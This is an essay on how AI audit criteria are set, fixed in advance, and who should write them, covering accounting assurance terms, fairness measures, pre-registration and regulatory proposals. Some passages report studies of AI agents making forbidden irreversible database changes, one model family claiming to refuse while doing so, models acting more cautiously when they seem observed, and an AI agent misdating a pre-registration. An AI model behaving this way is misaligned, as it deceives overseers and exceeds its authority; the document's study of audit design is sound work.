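# Audit standards for AI systems: fixing the criteria in advance, and who should write them

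## What an audit standard is

In an AI audit, an independent examiner compares an AI system, or the company that builds or runs it, with stated criteria and reports a conclusion to people who rely on it. An audit standard is a document that sets the criteria, the rules for carrying out the audit, or both. Outside accountants have long audited company accounts for investors and lenders, but AI audits are recent. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, and added that this would need "a meaningful set of safety and security standards" to audit against.

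People disagree about who should write such standards. Some want lawmakers and regulators to do it, some prefer standards bodies and the accounting profession, and others would leave much of it to the auditors. Most of the terms used in this debate come from accounting, where several ordinary words have narrow meanings.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to school districts and says the chatbot refuses to explain how to make weapons. A district wants to know whether this is true before it signs a contract, but it doesn't have the staff or access to find out. So the company hires an outside firm to check.

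The company is the auditee, the firm is the auditor, and the districts are the people who rely on the report. Accountants call them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. These terms come from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for examining anything other than past financial results. Accountants keep the word "audit" for financial statements and call the rest "assurance engagements", but people in AI mostly say "audit". Under ISAE 3000, the auditor cannot be the auditee or an intended user, and the auditee cannot be the only intended user. Here the company hires the auditor, but a regulator, a legislature or the districts could do so instead.

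The subject matter is what the auditor examines, in this case how the chatbot behaves when someone asks it for help with a weapon. The auditor has to test the version that schools get, with the same settings, or the result will apply to a different product.

An auditor can't yet test a system against the company's sentence, because it doesn't specify which weapons it covers or whether an answer that leaves out one step counts as a refusal. Somebody has to write down which requests belong to the class, what counts as refusing, how to draw the test requests, and a pass mark, such as refusal of at least 99 per cent. These are the criteria, which Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, define as verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly satisfy, clear enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each.

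Either the company or the auditor can run the tests. Accountants call it an attestation engagement when the company runs them and the auditor checks its work, and a direct engagement when the auditor runs them. Lam and colleagues, who worked mostly at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, see a trade-off. They think an auditor who tests the system directly is less likely to rubber-stamp the company's account of it, but one who checks someone else's tests keeps more critical distance. In their own procedure, the auditor checks the company's tests.

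Evidence is whatever the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, such as transcripts, system logs, interviews, or a written statement from the company that it has withheld nothing relevant. The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, and for AI even the quantity is hard to judge. One failure in 200 requests and ten failures in 2,000 both give a refusal rate of 99.5 per cent. If the auditor drew the requests at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate extends to nearly 3 per cent for the smaller sample and about 0.9 per cent for the larger, so only the larger sample supports a pass if the standard requires a 99 per cent refusal rate. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, lists sufficient sample size among the questions that auditors of AI have not settled.

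The last part is the conclusion, which goes into a written report. If the company advertised 99.5 per cent and the evidence points to 97, the gap is a misstatement, and it is material if it could reasonably influence a district's decision. The auditor may then give a qualified conclusion (the claim holds "except for" some matter) or an adverse one. If the evidence is too thin to support a conclusion, the auditor can decline to give one.

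### Three things that people call a standard

A complaint that AI audits "have no standards" can be about the criteria, the conduct rules or the auditor's qualifications, and it matters which.

Audit criteria can apply to the system or to the company. The refusal threshold above is a criterion for a system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, sets criteria for a company's policies, risk management and documentation. Meeting one kind of criteria doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Brown points out that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model whose outputs are biased.

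Conduct rules govern the audit itself. They make up most of the IAASB's ISAE 3000 and cover how to plan, how sceptical to be, what the report must contain, and how to keep records good enough for an experienced outsider to reconstruct the work. The rules are not specific to AI and can serve an audit of a hiring algorithm or of a hospital's waiting times, although some subjects eventually get their own standard. The IAASB (2025) has written one for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, which takes effect for reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

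Qualifications are requirements for the person or firm doing the audit. ISAE 3000 requires whoever leads the work to have training in audit technique and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. Outside experts can help, but the auditor remains responsible. The standard also binds auditors to a code of ethics that covers shareholdings in the client, family ties, the size of fees and the sale of other services. According to Brown, firms in AI seldom have both kinds of competence. People who can test a model often lack audit training, and trained auditors often can't test a model.

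An audit can be well specified in one of these respects and poorly specified in another. For the Digital Services Act, the European Commission modelled its rules for conducting audits on ISAE 3000. But Brown reports that criteria for judging how the algorithms behave, as opposed to the paperwork around them, were largely absent, so each audit firm wrote its own from the text of the law. His firm, BABL AI, had lobbied for the ISAE 3000 model, which may have influenced his praise for how well the rules worked but is less likely to explain his report of missing criteria. New York's hiring law does roughly the opposite. It specifies a calculation, the rates at which a tool selects or scores people across categories such as race and sex, and requires an independent auditor. But Lam and colleagues found that regulations of this sort left audit procedures largely open, with no consensus on how to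 do the work.

### Suitable criteria

Before accepting an audit under ISAE 3000, the auditor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB lists five traits of suitable criteria and separately requires that the criteria be available to the report's readers. The examples below apply the five traits to the school chatbot.

| Trait | Meaning | A criterion that has it | A criterion that lacks it |
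|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Helps the readers decide | The version on sale to schools refuses at least 99 per cent of weapons requests | The chatbot replies within two seconds |
| Complete | Omits nothing likely to change the readers' decision | Test requests include every language on offer, and requests dressed up as fiction or homework | All test requests are in English and state their purpose openly |
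| Reliable | Gives different auditors reasonably consistent results | An answer is a refusal if it contains no item from a written list of prohibited details | An answer is a refusal if the grader finds it responsible |
| Neutral | Free from bias | The auditor draws requests at random from the whole defined class | The company chooses the requests from those its filter already blocks |
| Understandable | The readers can follow it | The chatbot refuses at least 99 of every 100 requests | The safety classifier's mean logit exceeds 2.3 |
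| Available | The readers can consult it | The definitions, sampling method and pass mark appear in the report | The pass mark appears only in a confidential contract between company and auditor |

Some of the bad examples are measurable but irrelevant. Response time is easy to audit, but it is of no use to a district worried about weapons. Others are too vague to test. Brown's example is fairness. An auditor can't test the claim that a system "is fair", but can check whether its selection rates across demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance under a named measure.

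Two sets of criteria can both be suitable and still give different answers. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Similarly, an evaluator might test the chatbot on single requests or on whole conversations. A system that refuses 99.5 per cent of harmful requests passes a 99 per cent test applied to single requests. But if a pupil asks ten times, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 5 per cent, so the same system fails a 99 per cent test applied to whole conversations. Both measures are honest, and the choice between them depends on what the districts need to know.

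Under ISAE 3000, readers need access to the criteria but not to every detail of the procedure. Auditors can therefore withhold some details to make cheating harder, since a company that knows the test can train its model to pass it. The IAASB cautions auditors that discussing detailed procedures with the auditee can make those procedures too predictable. The auditor of the chatbot could publish the definition of a weapons request and the sampling method, and keep the 2,000 requests secret.

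If only some of the criteria are suitable, the auditor can examine just the part they cover and make the narrower scope clear. If none are, the auditor should normally decline the work. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing, and otherwise has to issue a qualified or adverse conclusion or disclaim one. This is one practical reason to settle the criteria early.

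### Where criteria come from

Criteria are "established" if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent due process. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may presume that established criteria are suitable, provided they are relevant to readers' needs and nothing indicates otherwise. This presumption can be wrong, because criteria that suit a regulator may still mislead the public.

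Criteria designed for one engagement get no such benefit. The auditor has to assess them on their merits, and the IAASB considers it desirable that the readers, or whoever hired the auditor, acknowledge that the criteria serve their purpose. If the criteria have a special purpose, the report must warn that the results may not suit another one. According to Brown, most AI audit criteria are still designed for one engagement, so individual auditors have to do this assessment themselves. Lam and colleagues would allow only standardised criteria that anyone can read. This is stricter than ISAE 3000, in which the IAASB also accepts criteria that only the intended readers can see, such as the terms of a contract.

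Many different parties can write audit criteria. A legislature can put them into a statute, and a regulator can fill in the detail. Standards bodies such as ISO write them by committee, and professional bodies such as the IAASB write conduct rules. Industry associations and academics publish criteria too, and some firms develop them for sale. The auditor can draft them for a particular job, or the buyers can put them into a purchase contract. The auditee can also write them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare AI companies with the companies' own stated safety and security policies, as well as with regulations and industry best practice.

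### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives its readers. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the auditor accepts of approving a materially wrong claim. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, so the auditor does less work, for example by examining fewer items or relying more on questions to staff, but the result must still add meaningfully to readers' confidence. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) equates limited assurance with a review of financial statements, the lighter alternative to a full financial audit.

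The wording of the conclusion shows which level of assurance the audit provides. With reasonable assurance, the chatbot's auditor would write that in the firm's opinion the system met the refusal criteria in all material respects, and with limited assurance, that nothing had come to the firm's attention to suggest that it did not. It is easy to misread the second conclusion as the first. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors work from samples and from evidence that is usually persuasive rather than conclusive.

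Criteria that are unsuitable for a higher level of assurance are also unsuitable for a lower one, and vice versa. A high level of assurance does not imply a demanding test. For example, an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a chatbot refuses half of all weapons requests.

For developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, which they label limited assurance, the auditor typically spends a few weeks testing one system through its ordinary programming interface and relies heavily on what the company says. They concede that this would not count as an audit in some other fields. The second level takes months, draws on internal documents and staff interviews, and corresponds to reasonable assurance. The third involves several years of oversight, and the fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception by the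 company. This goes well beyond ISAE 3000, under which an auditor may ordinarily accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Audits, evaluations and investigations

Policy texts also use "audit" more broadly. *AI assessments*, a paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the large accounting firm EY, found the word applied to any third-party examination of an AI system, including investigative journalism.

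An evaluation measures a system and leaves the reader to judge the result. For example, an evaluator might send a chatbot 2,000 requests and report that it refused 99.5 per cent of them. The same figure can serve as evidence in an audit once an independent auditor compares it with a criterion and takes responsibility for the verdict. Accountants also offer an intermediate service, "agreed-upon procedures", in which they carry out steps agreed with the client and report the findings without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB therefore excludes this service from ISAE 3000, its assurance standard.

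Investigations start from a suspicion or an open question. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) call this an audit in *Can AI be Auditable?*, although their own definition involves compliance with predefined standards. Lam and colleagues reserve the word for examinations with formal access to the system and a determinate outcome, such as pass or fail. They also exclude impact assessments, which end in an open list of risks. The narrower usage is more helpful for discussing standards, but an audit in this sense can miss harms outside its criteria that an investigator could report. For example, a chatbot that reliably refuses weapons requests but gives dangerous advice about self-harm would pass the school districts' audit.

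## Whether criteria should be fixed before an audit begins

Many people who write about AI audits want the criteria settled before the work starts, mainly because someone who has already seen the results can often find a measure that gives the verdict they prefer. An audit against written criteria can still miss a harm that nobody wrote down, like the school chatbot's dangerous advice about self-harm.

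### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Suppose an employer uses a tool to decide which applicants to interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified for the job. The tool picks 50 people from group A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 42 from group B, of whom 25 are qualified.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants picked | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
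| Share of qualified applicants picked | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.625 |
| Share of unqualified applicants picked | 10 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 1.7 |

US guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool's ratio is above 0.8 if the auditor counts all applicants, but well below it if the auditor counts only qualified ones. One could even argue that the tool favours group B, since unqualified applicants from B are more likely to get an interview than those from the other group. The measures disagree because the tool judges group B less accurately. It selects unqualified applicants from B in place of qualified ones, which doesn't show in the overall selection rate. Ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would give the same ratios. Whoever chooses the measure after seeing this table can therefore choose the verdict without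 misreporting any numbers.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. They trained a simple model on a US survey of medical spending to predict patients' use of health care, then compared its results for black and white patients on 12 fairness measures. Four measures indicated bias against white patients and eight indicated bias against black patients.

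The trick also works with a single measure and many groups. The survey has 134 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a patient is widowed. Even if a model treated everyone alike, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would flag about seven attributes by chance. Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. In Meding and Hagendorff's data, a 12-point racial gap on one measure was significant as a single comparison but not after a correction for 134. The right result depends on whether the auditor set out to examine race or searched through every attribute, which a reader can't tell from the numbers but could tell from a plan written before the audit.

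No such correction exists for a choice between measures, because they assess different things. In the argument over COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, the two sides used different measures. ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for either race. Both claims can be true, but COMPAS could not have satisfied both standards because the overall reoffending rates differed between the groups. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing and justifying the measure before the analysis, though they don't accuse either side of hunting for a convenient one. For COMPAS, this would have moved the argument to before courts relied on the scores, though I doubt it would have been easier to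 resolve.

### Counting every attempt

A company can also get a favourable verdict by running several tests and reporting only the best result. If a faulty system has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has about an 83 per cent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). If the rule requires it to pass all five, it gets through only about once in 400 attempts. Real tests overlap, so their results are rarely independent and 83 per cent is on the high side, but the company still gains from choosing what to report.

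Even an honest auditor needs a rule for how many times to run each test, because AI agents don't behave the same way each time. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models access to simulated business databases and compared each database before and after the agent's work. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making an irreversible change. Across 2,128 runs, no model did damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run would have missed it 80 per cent of the time. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would miss the problem 84 per cent of the time. At that rate, an auditor needs 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the damage at least once. A standard that requires "a successful test"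 without giving a number of runs lets the auditor choose how many to do.

An audit's result also depends on which evidence the auditor checks. One family of models made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused. An auditor who graded only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal and missed the damage visible in the database.

Khurdi had also pre-registered the study, which means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan required at least eight damaging combinations in a fresh set of models before the miss rate could count as confirmed. The fresh set contained only five, so Khurdi had to report that result as underpowered, although it pointed the same way. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration for audits of AI companies because an auditor who has stated the questions, measures and conditions for success can't quietly change them to fit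 early findings.

### What the company and the readers gain

Fixing the criteria in advance also gives the auditee a chance to meet them. The employer in the example could have its tool retrained on better data about group B, but only if it knew in time that the audit would measure how the tool treated qualified applicants. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on audit standards by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces a letter in which trade associations asked for clear standards that companies, shareholders, the public and courts could use to evaluate audit reports. The associations were opposing another bill on AI auditors, and a demand for mature standards can also be a way to delay audits, but the request is still reasonable.

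Fixing the criteria in advance gives readers a result they can check. With the definitions and the data, anyone can recompute a ratio of 0.84, but not a finding that a tool is "responsible". Readers who want to compare two tools also need both auditors to use the same criteria, which is much harder to arrange than a dated plan for one audit. If one auditor counts all applicants and the other counts only the qualified ones, readers can't use their ratios to rank the tools, even if both auditors chose their criteria in advance.

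### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure they call the "criterion audit" and worked out the details for New York City's hiring law. A criterion audit must measure compliance with a law or another set of requirements, using standardised public criteria. Auditors need standardised training and accreditation, and they must publish at least part of the results.

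The auditor starts with the legal text, whose only explicit technical requirement is a comparison of selection or scoring rates across groups. Lam and colleagues expanded this into 14 criteria. Eight concern the calculation and require, for example, that the company define the tool, describe the dataset, state what counts as a positive outcome and disclose the ratios for every disfavoured group. Three concern governance, such as whether a named party is accountable for the risk of bias, and three require a risk assessment. Sub-criteria describe the evidence that would satisfy each criterion. For instance, a company has to justify its choice of positive outcome so the auditor can judge whether interview rates or hiring rates make more sense.

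The audit then proceeds in five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and what testing it has had, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms an initial opinion on whether they meet it.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, perhaps by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
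4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may first correct factual errors and material omissions.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

In the hiring example, the employer would document that "selected" means invited to interview, submit the records of 200 applicants and report a ratio of 0.84. The auditor would watch someone repeat the calculation. The auditor would also look at statistical significance, and the difference between 50 and 42 selections per hundred could easily be due to chance. The tool would probably do well. It would do equally well on the criterion for impact ratios if the ratio were 0.5, because that criterion, like the law behind it, requires disclosure and sets no pass mark. The ratio of 0.625 for qualified applicants might never come up.

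Lam and colleagues expect auditors to share what they learn across the three parts of the audit. In their example, a hiring tool spreads candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first. An auditor who reads about this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the calculation, who can then ask whether the chosen measure accounts for it. The method therefore leaves considerable room for judgement within its fixed criteria.

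Choosing the criteria also requires judgement. The governance and risk-assessment requirements aren't in the New York law. Lam and colleagues added them because they think nobody can rely on the calculation without knowing how the company handles bias. Another firm could read the same law and stop at eight criteria. Fixing the criteria first doesn't remove this discretion, but it lets others inspect the choices before anyone knows who will pass. Lam and colleagues' firm, BABL AI, has used the framework for paid audits since 2022, and they acknowledge a business interest in audits being widely adopted.

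### The case against a fixed list

A list of criteria contains only what its writers thought of, and the most capable AI models have an enormous range of uses. Anthropic, which develops such models, adopted a voluntary safety policy in 2023 that relied on tests specified in advance to show whether a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. It dropped them in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such tests could miss emerging risks or indicate danger well short of the real threshold, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company now makes an argument about the risk and cites whatever evidence seems best. It benefits from this flexibility, since it is the one being examined. But Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry, that a narrow scope can let a company keep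 its commitments in form while critical risks go unexamined. They want loosely structured attempts to break a system to continue alongside standardised audits.

Companies can also train a model to pass a test they know, as the chatbot company could if it got hold of the auditor's weapons requests. The score would go up, but pupils would be no safer. Lam and colleagues admitted in 2024 that companies could reverse-engineer their criteria too, but saw no immediate cause for concern.

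Models may also behave differently when tested, even if the company has done nothing to cause it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko described an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the models appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. Open-ended testing has this problem too, since a model may recognise an auditor who improvises, but a fixed and familiar test is easier to recognise.

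Criteria go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of the four revisions changed or clarified a capability threshold. The threshold for AI that automates research and development changed in both April and July, and the company concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a developer can't keep its own definition unchanged for six months, a legislature or an international committee will struggle to write one that lasts for years.

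Perhaps the most serious objection is that a weak criterion can be worse than none. Buyers of an unaudited system at least know that nobody has checked it, but a certificate may lead them to stop asking. Lam and colleagues use the term "audit-washing" for audits that distract from harms or even excuse them. The hiring tool, for example, would pass at 0.84 under a standard that fixed overall selection rate as the criterion in advance, even though it turned away half the qualified applicants in group B. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes the same point about research: writing the plan first encourages people to notice when a measure drifts away from what they care about, but it can't guarantee that the measure was good.

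### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

Some of this dispute comes from using one kind of examination for two purposes. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), separates compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with existing standards, as in a business audit or certification. Risk assurance starts from an open-ended question about how a system works and what harm it might do. It includes impact assessments and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

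CDEI thought people often picked the wrong tool, either asking for a burdensome impact assessment where a simple check against a common standard would do, or expecting a compliance audit to discover risks that nobody had defined. It suggested compliance assurance for basic quality and safety problems that recur in many settings, and risk assurance for problems specific to one setting. For the school chatbot, an auditor would use fixed criteria to test whether it refused weapons requests, while a red team looked for what else could go wrong when a pupil used it. The red team might well discover the self-harm advice, and the next version of the criteria could cover it.

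This arrangement is weakest on independence. CDEI considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but not strictly necessary for risk assurance, which depends on the judgement of whoever conducts it, often a company executive. Harms missing from the list may then be examined less independently, and the school districts may never hear about them.

CDEI also doubted that any single concept of fairness would be accepted everywhere, and saw value in a menu of accepted measures that people could choose from for each context. This is sensible as long as they choose before they see the results. Otherwise the hiring tool's auditor can choose among three defensible verdicts.

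### Anthropic's proposals of 2024 and 2026

Anthropic has argued for outside examination that is independent and open-ended. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) predicted that the law would eventually require third-party testing of widely deployed models. But the company thought that nobody yet knew which standards to test against, and that the way to find out was to build a trial version and learn from it. After some practice runs, developers would run a fast, automated test designed to miss as little as possible, and experts would examine anything it flagged. Anthropic warned that a test that was easy to run but didn't measure safety would achieve nothing, while an accurate but difficult one would favour companies with more money.

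By June 2026, Anthropic wanted legislation. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that large developers publish a report at least every six months on the risks of their models in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and question the developer. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the report contained enough information, its reasoning was sound, its redactions were justified, and the evaluator agreed with its estimate of each risk. The framework includes no pass mark or list of required tests.

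The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a shift from careful iteration to binding rules. That is true of the obligation to undergo evaluation, but Anthropic's position on the criteria has changed much less. Anthropic would now fix who reviews the report, what reviewers can see and which questions they must answer, but would still leave the acceptable level of risk to judgement.

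Unlike an auditor bound to a checklist, an evaluator with this freedom can reject a bad measure. Illinois legislators took a narrower approach in SB 315, which they passed in 2026. Under the bill, auditors report whether a developer has substantially complied with its requirements. A developer that faithfully followed a weak safety plan might still do well in such an audit, whereas Anthropic's evaluator could say that the plan was weak.

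The drawback of open-ended review is that two competent evaluators may read the same report and disagree, and the public has no agreed measure for choosing between them. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that people may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment. In its framework, it also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous reviewer. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on predefined criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. This would reintroduce fixed criteria, but for judging the evaluators. The open-ended review is also limited to four kinds of catastrophe, so it probably wouldn't cover bad advice to a distressed pupil.

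Anthropic combines the two approaches for its risk reports. Outside reviewers comment on the reasoning in some of the reports, and roughly once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, without judging the outcomes.

### Fixing the procedure and hiding the test items

Several proposals are meant to keep the benefits of advance criteria and avoid the worst objections. One is to publish the goals, the procedure and the reporting rule but keep the test items secret. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a detailed version for checking whether an AI research agent has really improved on earlier work. Before the run, the evaluator registers the task, the model, its tools and budget, the baseline to beat, the rules for stopping and selecting a result, and the statistical analysis. The remaining reference data and the final scores stay sealed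 until the selection rule has picked the agent's entry. To pass the first stage, the entry must beat the baseline by a minimum set in advance, even at the low end of the confidence interval.

The protocol also counts every audit that someone starts against a fixed allowance for error, even if they never finish it. A company therefore can't run five tests, abandon four and report the fifth as if it had been the only one.

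For the school chatbot, the sealed items would be the weapons requests. Brundage and colleagues would also have the company promise not to view, keep or train on them without the auditor's consent. They suggest planting distinctive marker text among the test items so an auditor can later detect whether a model has trained on them.

Registering a test before a model is released can also help. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the risk that people who use language models in research could try different configurations until one gives the answer they want. The study ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered a full protocol, and then applied it to six models that came out afterwards. Researchers couldn't tune the protocol to those models because they weren't available yet. However, a developer can still tune its next model to a published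 test, so an auditor who used this approach would also need secret test items.

Secrecy makes cheating harder, but readers can no longer check the items and have to trust the auditor or a body that oversees auditors. It also doesn't address unforeseen harms or a badly chosen measure. To handle unforeseen harms, an auditor can give a verdict on the fixed criteria and describe unexpected dangers separately. Khurdi's plan made a similar division. It put the two most advanced models outside the main study and labelled their results exploratory, so the paper reports them but doesn't count them as confirmation. Dividing an audit report this way would reconcile two recommendations from Brundage and colleagues that otherwise conflict, pre-registration and the freedom to widen the scope as problems emerge. However, the approach depends on buyers reading the whole report, and many will read only the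 verdict.

### Changing the criteria on the record

Another compromise lets auditors change the criteria if they log and justify every change. Plans often change a great deal. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 amendments to its rules for comparing prediction models, even though the rules were registered in advance. Each amendment had a verification record, every negative result was kept, and four defective runs were halted. An auditor's log would also need to record whether the auditor had seen any results before making the change. Someone who replaces an ambiguous definition before testing starts has probably improved the audit, but the same edit after a failed test looks like an attempt to turn the failure into a pass.

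A log can show that criteria were fixed in advance only if its dates are accurate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under a human author's direction. The paper discloses that one analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed the result, in a document that said the registration came first. The author withdrew the document and now calls the analysis unregistered. Readers know about the late registration because the paper disclosed it, and a less candid author could have left it out.

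An outside party can solve this by holding the plan or time-stamping it. If the plan has to stay secret, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from the document and changes if anyone alters a word. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether an evaluation's developers made a publicly verifiable plan before building it, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a pre-registration protocol for AI evaluations. Hardly anyone seems to pre-register evaluations yet. According to the funding pitch *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the *Evaluation Cards* team looked at 635 benchmarks and found the pre-registration field filled in for 0.0 per cent of them. The pitch is for a tool to fill this gap, so its author has a reason to stress the figure.

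Logging changes to the criteria answers much of the complaint that fixed criteria go stale. It also exposes attempts to fit the criteria to the result, but it doesn't prevent them. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog, the company thought that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the level of risk. Anyone can read this and disagree, but Anthropic had to meet the standard and also had the power to relax it, so disagreement has no effect unless somebody else can refuse the change.

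### Letting results expire

The remaining proposal is to give each result an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to name what it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. A material change to any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until an auditor reviewed it. Slow-changing matters like governance might need a full review once or twice a year, while automated monitoring would watch settings that change from day to day. If the chatbot company swapped in a new model during the school holidays, the districts would not start the term relying on a test of the old one.

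It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on how large a change in an AI model's capabilities should trigger a new review. Reviews can also be triggered too often. Anthropic's early policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, and the company found that this pushed its teams into running frequent evaluations when they could have been developing better ones. It then extended the interval to six months.

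Audit criteria need expiry dates, just as audit results do. California's SB 813, as it stood in July 2026, would have had a state commission review its audit standards at least once a year, and Anthropic's framework contains a similar annual review of which developers the rules cover. A year is a long time given how often Anthropic has been revising its own thresholds. Without a regular review of the criteria, an auditor can keep retesting the hiring tool on overall selection rates and recertify it each time, while the tool keeps rejecting qualified applicants in group B.

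## The case for standards set by law and regulators

An auditor can measure how often the hiring tool picks qualified applicants from group B. Those applicants also have a stake in whether employers may use a tool that rejects half of them, but they had no say in choosing the tool or the auditor. Supporters of public standards therefore want lawmakers, or regulators who answer to them, to write the criteria.

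### Acceptable risk as a public choice

The school chatbot raises the same issue. If pupils sent it a million weapons requests a year, a pass mark of 99 per cent would permit 10,000 harmful answers, and one of 99.9 per cent would permit 1,000. But a chatbot cautious enough to meet the stricter mark would probably also refuse more innocent chemistry questions. An auditor can count both kinds of error, but counting them doesn't settle how many innocent questions it is worth refusing to prevent one harmful answer. The people a weapon might injure have no contract with the company or the school district, so they can influence the pass mark only through politics.

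A legal rule also binds every company. When employers can choose among three defensible measures, an audit firm that insists on counting only qualified applicants may lose clients to one that counts everybody. A law that specifies the measure ends that competition, although audit firms can still compete on how hard they look for problems.

Unlike other standard-setters, governments can force an unwilling company to open its records and fine it for misleading the public. A standards body can only withhold a certificate, and a large customer can only refuse to buy. This is a strong argument for compulsory audits but a weaker one for having government write the criteria, because a legislature can order access and punish obstruction while leaving the criteria to somebody else, as American lawmakers mostly did in 2026.

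### The proposal for an audit standards board

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent body to write and keep revising standards for AI audits. They think the usual alternatives are inadequate and that some are harmful.

Manheim and colleagues argue that transparency is not enough, because a company can disclose a danger without reducing it. Internal auditors have good access to engineers and can start early, but outsiders have little reason to trust their results. Manheim and colleagues compare an AI company that sets its own audit standards to a business that sets the standards for auditing its own books. They also want audit reports to include problems that the company fixed during the audit. For example, an auditor might find that a school chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, and the company might then train it to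 refuse that request. If the report left out the original failure, it might show no problem even though a differently worded request still worked.

Manheim and colleagues argue that standards do harm when they multiply and go out of date. Companies, academics and governments keep publishing new ones, and nobody has the authority to retire obsolete ones. They also warn that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could leave AI companies in control of the standards, and that voluntary schemes can give an illusion of responsibility while keeping regulators out. A fixed standard can also miss a danger that appears after it is written. Until early 2023, most people assumed that models which only output text couldn't carry out projects with many steps. Then AutoGPT, a program that linked several instances of a language model, showed that they could, and no internal audit had tested for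 this ability.

The board that Manheim and colleagues propose would include developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public, including people harmed by AI systems. It would issue guidance as problems arose, as the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) does for accounting. It would set broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained a model, and add detailed rules that it could revise often. Manheim and colleagues distrust fixed numerical thresholds because companies tend to aim for the threshold and stop there. For example, a chatbot company that needs 99 per cent has little reason to pay for 99.9.

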